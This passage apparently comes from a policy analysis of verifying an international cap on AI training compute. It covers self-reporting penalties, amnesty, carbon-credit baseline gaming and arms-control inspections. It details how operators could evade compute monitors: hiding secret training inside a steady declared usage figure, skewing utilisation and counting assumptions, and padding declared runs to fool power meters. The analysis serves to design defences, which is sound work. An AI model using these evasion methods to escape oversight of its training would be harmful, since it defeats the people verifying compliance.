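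The presumption would still deter some operators. Suppose 100 operators could break the cap, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 20. Before the presumption, silence carries the lowest expected penalty for cheating, 6, so the 70 operators that would gain more than 6 cheat silently. The verifier catches 21 of them and misses 49. Once the presumption applies, a false declaration carries the lowest expected penalty, 8, so 60 operators cheat by declaring falsely. The verifier catches 12 of them and misses 48. The presumption prevents ten breaches, but the number that go undetected falls by only one.

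Most of the increase in the penalty is also wasted. Once the penalty for silence reaches about 27, a cheat's expected penalty for staying silent equals the 8 expected for a false declaration, and every remaining cheat switches to declaring falsely. Raising the penalty from 27 to 40 deters nobody else from breaking the cap. It only increases the penalty for honest operators who failed to declare and can't prove how small their runs were.

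This changes if false declarations are easier to catch than silence, and they may well be, since a declaration gives the verifier a place to look and a number to test. In the earlier measurement example, a verifier could reject a declaration of 6 × 10^23 FLOP about 62% of the time if the true figure was 1.2 × 10^24, so with a penalty of 40 the false declaration would be worth −14.8. If the operator instead declared 9.9 × 10^23 for the same run, the verifier could reject it only about 13.5% of the time, and the false declaration would be worth +4.6. A presumption about silence therefore works much better when verifiers can also catch false declarations close to the cap.

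Confiscating the model whenever inspectors caught a cheat would also help. A false declaration would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, while silence would be worth +1 before the presumption and −5 after it. However, an operator with a hidden copy would keep much of the gain from cheating.

### Lower penalties for owning up

A treaty can also encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for parties that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how this can save enforcement effort without weakening deterrence. In its model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on those who have done harm. Anyone who confesses first receives a smaller penalty r and avoids examination. People who have done harm will confess if r is no more than p × s, their expected penalty if they keep quiet.

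If the authority sets r, the penalty for confessing, exactly equal to p × s, the average penalty for breaking the rule stays the same, so the same people break it, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. With an examination rate of 30% and a penalty of 40, the penalty for confessing would be 12. If 100 out of 1,000 operators had broken the rule and confessed, the authority would examine 30% of the other 900, which is 270 examinations instead of 300. The saving is modest because it comes only from the people who confess, and it would be smaller still under a treaty that nearly everyone obeyed. Confessing also benefits people who dislike risk, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger one.

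When offences differ in seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should impose the maximum penalty for lying and examine people less often the more they admit. The right examination rate for someone who pays r on confessing is:

(R − r) ÷ (s − r)

Here R is what an offender pays for confessing to the worst offence, and s is the most that anyone can pay in total. With R at 12 and s at 40, the authority would examine 30% of those who admit nothing, 20% of those who admit a lesser offence and pay 5, and none of those who admit the worst. A serious offender then expects to pay 12 whatever it admits, so it has nothing to gain from lying. A compute verifier could likewise concentrate its checks on operators that declare nothing or very little. But it would still want to inspect an operator that admitted breaking the cap, because the resulting model would still exist.

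The savings from self-reporting depend on how the authority looks for violations. If it knows that someone committed an offence but not who, one confession ends the investigation. That might happen if an unknown developer released a model that was clearly trained with more compute than permitted. But if inspectors have to watch every site constantly, a confession saves almost nothing. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on continuous monitoring, so it would gain less from self-reporting than a treaty based on spot checks.

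If every guilty party confesses, the only people the authority later punishes for staying silent are innocent people whom examiners have mistakenly found guilty. Kaplow and Shavell still find that errors increase the advantage of self-reporting, because the authority has to examine more people to maintain the same deterrence, so each confession saves more work. But when a treaty's measurements are often wrong, the risk of punishing innocent operators is a reason to give them a good chance to contest the findings.

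A deeper difficulty in applying the model to a cap is that Kaplow and Shavell treat the penalty for confessing much like a tax, so anyone who values the forbidden act highly enough will pay it and go ahead. Governments that fear superintelligence won't want to sell permission to exceed the cap. The model suits undeclared legal runs much better, as well as runs that narrowly exceed the cap by accident.

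### Amnesty for late corrections

An operator that failed to declare a legal run, or declared the wrong figure by mistake, needs a way to correct the record. If doing so brings the full penalty, it will probably keep quiet.

Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests that the discount should shrink as evidence builds up. If the full penalty is 40, an operator with a 10% chance of being caught should pay about 4 to correct its record. The payment should rise to about 24 once a satellite image has raised that chance to 60%, and to 38 once inspectors have nearly proved the case and the chance is 95%. An amnesty that stayed open until the inspectors arrived would let operators break the rules and confess without penalty only if someone started asking questions.

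The treaty would presumably also require an operator that breached the cap to hand over the model, which makes confessing much less attractive. In the three-choice example, an operator that cheats and stays silent expects to come out 4 ahead when the penalty is 20. If it confesses, it pays no penalty but loses the model and ends with zero. Confessing is better only if the chance of being caught rises above 50%. A penalty of 40 lowers that threshold to 25% for both silence and false declarations, and announcing an inspection might be enough to raise the chance of being caught above it. Harsh penalties and an amnesty can therefore support each other.

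Late correction would also make any presumption about the remaining undeclared runs more accurate. In the earlier calculation, if 5% of runs under the cap went undeclared, an undeclared run had a 28% chance of having broken the cap. If honest operators later declared four fifths of those runs under the cap and no cheat corrected its record, the chance for a run still undeclared would rise to 66%.

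How soon a party reports also matters. Kaplow and Shavell mention that early notice of a toxic spill can make the damage easier to limit. Similarly, an operator that promptly reports an illegal run may give inspectors the chance to secure the model before anyone copies it.

No discount will persuade everyone to declare. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people underestimate the risk of punishment, some know that detection is unlikely in their case, and some don't realise they have done anything wrong. Scher and colleagues argue that the reporting threshold is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, but a student with access to a large university cluster still could.

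### When honesty is expensive

Declaring a training run could place a heavy burden on an honest operator, whereas disclosure theory assumes that telling the truth imposes no burden of its own. If a legal run is worth 20 to its operator and there is a 25% chance that an inspector will veto it, declaring it lowers its expected value by 5, before counting any delay. Declaring also risks leaking the sensitive training data that Scher and colleagues want to protect, which includes health and banking information and trade secrets.

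With a 30% chance of being caught and a penalty of 20, an honest operator will declare a legal run only if doing so costs less than 6. A presumption that doubles the penalty raises that limit to 12, but only for operators who couldn't rebut it. Those who expect to prove that their runs were legal still face a penalty of 20 and have no new reason to declare. Halving the cost of declaring would lead every operator whose cost had been below 12 to declare, whether or not it had kept good records.

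Making declarations less burdensome also makes lying easier. The three-choice example left out the burden of scrutiny. If scrutiny reduces a false declarer's expected result by 3, from +2 to −1, it is better off obeying the cap. If scrutiny reduces the result by only 1, to +1, lying is again the better choice. A treaty can reasonably offer faster decisions and better protection for secrets, but it should improve its checks at the same time.

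Better outside surveillance won't always help the verifier. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that under some conditions, when disclosing verifiable information is burdensome, the recipient can end up worse off with better information from elsewhere. Suppose the burden of declaring a run is 5 for an honest operator, and the harm from the suspicion that silence attracts is 6, so the operator declares. If new satellites made the verifier likely to work out anyway that the run was legal, the harm from silence might fall to 4. The operator would then stop declaring, and the verifier would lose the code, data and logs that come with a declaration. Kartik and colleagues don't find this problem when the burdensome act is concealing or falsifying information, which is another reason to keep the burden of honest declarations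 low and that of false ones high.

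## Can a declaration fix a baseline that serves the party that made it?

Making honest declarations easier would bring the verifier more of them, but the operator would still write each one. The operator's figure becomes the baseline against which everyone compares later evidence. An operator can exploit this without telling a provable lie, because it chooses what the figure includes and which assumptions it rests on. The history of carbon credits suggests that self-reported baselines are often wrong in the reporter's favour.

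### Only changes need explaining

Suppose a facility declares that it uses 500,000 chip-hours a month to run models for users, but it actually uses 350,000 for that and the other 150,000 for secret training. If the verifier accepts the first month's figure and afterwards asks only about changes, it will never ask about the secret training, because the monthly figure stays the same. At 40% utilisation, 150,000 H100 chip-hours produce about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the secret run would pass a cap of 10^24 in the fifth month. Kimpson found the same weakness in a monitor for a single chip, where training during the reference recording hid later training.

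A published figure can also become a baseline simply because people repeat it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developers trained it partly on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, a technique called distillation. The budget leaves out the cost of training R1.

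### The same chips on either side of the cap

An operator can also choose favourable assumptions. Suppose it declares a run on 1,000 H100s for just over 31 days, or about 749,000 chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, the run would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within a cap of 10^24. At 45%, the same chip-hours would produce 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap. The run reaches the cap at 37.5%, and all three utilisation rates are within the normal range for language models.

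The operator has to forecast utilisation before the run, so a forecast of 30% may be honest. If the chips turn out to be faster, whether the run is legal depends on when the operator stops. If it stops after the planned number of training tokens, the run will need only about 499,000 chip-hours and will be legal. If it keeps training for the full 31 days, the run will break the cap, even though the number of chips and the dates match the declaration exactly.

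Other choices can move a run across the cap too:

| Choice | Lower count (FLOP) | Higher count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation over 749,000 chip-hours | 30%: 8 × 10^23 | 45%: 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Calculations that the chips repeat | Left out: 8 × 10^23 | Included: 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers | Each counts as half: 6 × 10^23 | Each counts as one: 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Discarded trial versions of the model | Left out: 8 × 10^23 | Included: 1.1 × 10^24 |
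| Average of 7.2 × 10^23 and 1.44 × 10^24 | Harmonic mean: 9.6 × 10^23 | Geometric mean: 1.02 × 10^24 |

Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and the table applies the same ratio to a smaller run. The choice of average, discussed earlier, is unsettled because Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in an annex.

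An operator could skew three assumptions in its favor by a factor of 1.2 each without any of them looking unreasonable on its own. Because the factors multiply, it could then present a run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP as one of about 8.1 × 10^23.

### Declaring more than the run needs

An operator may also want to declare too high a figure. Suppose it declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP but needs only 6 × 10^23, and uses the other 3 × 10^23 to further train a model that existed before the treaty. That further training would be three times the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But the facility's chip-hour ledger would still balance, because the declared run would appear to have used all the chip-hours.

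This trick would also weaken the power-meter checks described earlier. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work took place when they calculated how much hidden computation a meter could miss, and they note that the meter can't confirm this. Baker and colleagues describe a related trick, where an operator pads its code with unnecessary instructions so that the declared work takes up more of the chips' time.

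A high declared figure also makes a breach of the cap harder to catch because it leaves a smaller gap between the declared and true figures, as in the earlier measurement example.

### When the operator cites its approval

Suppose inspectors approve the run declared at 30% utilisation, and a year later the logs show 45%. The operator may reply that it stated its assumption openly and that the inspectors signed the form. Their approval would prove that they allowed the run, but not that they had checked the arithmetic behind it.

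International law gives this reply some support, because a state that stays silent about another's document can lose the right to object to it. In 1962 the International Court of Justice considered whether the temple of Preah Vihear belonged to Cambodia or Thailand. A 1904 treaty had put the border along the watershed, and French officers then drew a map that placed the temple in Cambodia, which France controlled. Thailand received the map in 1908 and raised no objection for decades. The Court held that Thailand had accepted the map, without deciding whether it followed the true watershed.

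A treaty body that receives an operator's declarations for years without comment could end up in a similar position. The operator could argue that the body had accepted the method used in them to count compute.

### What happened with carbon credits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project has supposedly kept out of the atmosphere. The number of credits depends on the baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The developer usually proposes the baseline, and earns more credits if it is high.

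Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied factories that earned credits by destroying two industrial waste gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. They found that every project increased its waste gas generation to unprecedented levels once extra gas could earn extra credits.

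Those factories could change the quantity they were measuring, so they didn't have to falsify the measurement. An AI operator could similarly run its chips at 30% utilisation while the verifier established a baseline, and at 45% afterwards.

Forest projects earn credits by preventing deforestation that would otherwise have happened. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, compared each of 26 project sites in six countries with a weighted combination of similar areas that had no project. Most projects hadn't significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The projects with enough published data had expected to generate about 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of these represented real reductions. Verra, which certifies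 many such projects, has disputed the study's choice of comparison areas.

Some of the error may have been accidental. In an earlier study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and colleagues (2020) found that the baselines assumed too much deforestation partly because deforestation across the region had fallen. Developers earned money from the error, so they had little reason to correct it.

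The carbon evidence applies only partly to AI. Nobody can observe how many trees would have fallen without a project, whereas a training run actually happens and leaves records. The evidence is therefore most relevant to the parts of a declaration that are forecasts or hard to observe, such as expected utilisation and idle time. It is less relevant to the number of chips, which an inspector can count.

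Dean and Larsen expect some of the same problems in company reports on compute. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are computing outside the company's own facilities and misclassifying research, and they warn that both can happen without explicit deception. They suggest that companies state outright that they do neither, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the companies say don't advance AI capabilities.

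Developers' figures could even move the legal thresholds. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run was 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25. A company that announced a run of 5 × 10^26 would raise it to 5 × 10^25, and some of its other models might escape scrutiny. They warn that leading developers might disclose information strategically to influence such a threshold, though they give no example of this happening. They see a similar risk in regular reviews.

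### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chooses how to count | Counting rules fixed in advance | New training methods may not fit the rules |
| The operator chooses the utilisation | Two independent estimates, with the verifier choosing its own assumptions | Slow but honest operators look suspicious |
| All the figures come from the operator | Records from cloud companies and electricity suppliers | They show chip time or energy, not FLOP |
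| The operator changes its story later | Time-stamped records, sealed before the run | A sealed record can still be false |
| Nobody checks the first figure | Extra inspections at the start | The operator can wait until they end |
| The operator declares too much | A final figure after the run | Padding inside the run may go unnoticed |
| The operator cites its approval | A rule that a declaration binds only its author | Operators may give less detail |

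The draft by Scher and colleagues already has one rule of this kind. An operator's total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The operator therefore can't halve its total by counting each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one.

Researchers disagree about what else to count. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded trial versions, since these contribute more to general knowledge than to the final model. Casper and colleagues want to count all the computation used to develop the final system, because developers could use any exclusion to hide part of a project. They note that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, published one of the only two earlier sets of guidelines, and that its guidelines leave out the computation used to train the model that the final one is distilled from.

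The two groups' positions are reversed on safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, if the developer gives a justification that an auditor can check. Erben and colleagues oppose such an exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable. Their position seems safer near a cap, because an exemption would let an operator label 3 × 10^23 FLOP of a 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP run as safety training and reduce the counted compute to 9 × 10^23.

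For utilisation, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the operator's chips worked efficiently. It can then calculate how much chip time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

At an assumed utilisation of 60%, a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would use only about 375,000 of the 749,000 chip-hours in the example. The operator would have to account for the rest. If its chips ran at 30% utilisation, the training logs should show that.

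This method puts inefficient operators at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so assuming a single high figure would often be wrong. The verifier could instead base its assumption on similar work on similar machines. Baker and colleagues also mention giving technical help to operators whose code is slow.

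A second estimate is independent only if its data come from someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company or an electricity supplier. Where a regulator has no power to demand cloud records, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could request their own and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have a reason to do this, but a dishonest one could leave out the records from a second cloud company.

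### Sealing the record before the run

An operator that expects 45% utilisation could claim after an accusation that it had always expected 30%. To prevent this, a treaty could require the operator to give the verifier a hash of its planning documents before training starts. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The operator would keep the documents themselves private unless a dispute arose. It would then have to disclose them, and the verifier could use the hash to check whether they were the originals.

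The fingerprints of network traffic proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* are hashes too. The operator keeps the data and can watch the link to the verifier to make sure it carries only hashes.

A hash doesn't prove that the documents are true. An operator could prepare two plans, one with 30% utilisation and one with 45%, seal both, and later open whichever suited it. The treaty would therefore have to allow only one sealed plan for each run, with any changes added as dated amendments.

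### Inspecting the baseline early

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the number of tanks, aircraft and other weapons that countries could keep in Europe. Each country had to declare its holdings 30 days after the treaty entered into force. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary on the treaty, the first 120 days were a "baseline validation period", when countries had to accept more inspections of their declared sites than they would in the treaty's final, permanent phase, and couldn't refuse them. After three years of reductions, countries could check the new totals during another 120 days of extra inspections.

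Extra inspections at the start are a good use of a verifier's time because every later comparison relies on the first figures. Suppose an operator has 50 facilities and has falsified the figures for five. If inspectors visit 10 at random and recognise any false figures they see, they have about a 69% chance of finding at least one. If they visit 20, the chance rises to about 93%.

For compute, inspectors could use the first visit to count the chips and calibrate their measurements. They should return later without warning, since an operator could slow its chips down for the first visit.

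Under the European treaty, a country's declaration could also affect how many inspections it had to accept, because that number depended on how many "objects of verification" it had, such as brigades and separately located battalions. A country could choose to treat a battalion within 15 kilometres of its brigade's headquarters as part of the brigade, so it could legally reduce its inspections by grouping its units. A compute treaty should fix in advance what counts as one facility, so that an operator can't reduce its inspections by grouping neighbouring buildings.

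### Should a declaration bind only its author?

A treaty could also make a declaration binding on the operator that made it but not on the verifier. Tax returns work similarly. Taxpayers are responsible for what they sign, and a tax office can usually still audit a return after accepting it.

Under this rule, the operator that declared 30% utilisation couldn't claim that the inspectors' approval had settled the matter. The verifier could recalculate the run at 45%. The operator could still prove the lower figure with its logs, but not with the declaration alone.

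The rule treats the two sides differently because the operator chose the assumptions and has the data to test them, while the inspectors may have had only a few days to study the plan.

The main objection is that such a rule would discourage operators from giving details. Suppose each fact in a declaration has a 5% chance of being wrong through an innocent mistake. A declaration with ten separate facts would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 10% for a declaration with only two. If the verifier could use every error against the operator, the operator's lawyers would advise it to write as little as possible.

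A treaty can address much of this by listing what every declaration must contain. It should also distinguish facts from forecasts. An operator can fairly be held to the number of chips it has installed, but for utilisation it should only have to show that its forecast was honest. It could declare a range for utilisation, as it can for the length of the run. Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates if they explain each one in an itemised report.

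Plans also change during training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the operator reports any it makes. If an operator reports a change on time, the difference from its original declaration shouldn't count against it.

Approval should still give the operator some protection. If the operator fully disclosed its assumptions and the inspectors approved them, it would be unfair to punish it for relying on their decision. The verifier could correct the count and stop the run without imposing a penalty. A time limit on reopening old declarations would also help, as long as it didn't protect operators that had lied.

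### When is a biased declaration better than none?

A biased declaration is still useful if it contains details that other evidence can contradict, as North Korea's plutonium inventory did. The declaration of 8 × 10^23 FLOP might list 1,000 H100s, 31 days of training, 13.3 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. To use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a model of that size, the operator would have to train it on 15 trillion tokens. To hide the extra tokens, it would have to falsify its logs and make them agree with the copies of the model saved during training. The assumption of 30% utilisation still favours the operator, but the verifier now knows to check the token count.

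A declaration also makes some tests possible, because a verifier can rerun work only if the operator has described it. Kimpson and colleagues needed such reruns to set their lowest limits on hidden computation.

A vague promise to stay under 10^24 FLOP may do harm if it makes the verifier less careful. Suppose a thorough inspection of an undeclared facility would catch a hidden breach 50% of the time. If the verifier trusted a declaration and did a lighter check that caught only 30%, the verifier would have been better off without the declaration. An operator therefore shouldn't get fewer random inspections for filing a declaration until someone has checked the figures in it.
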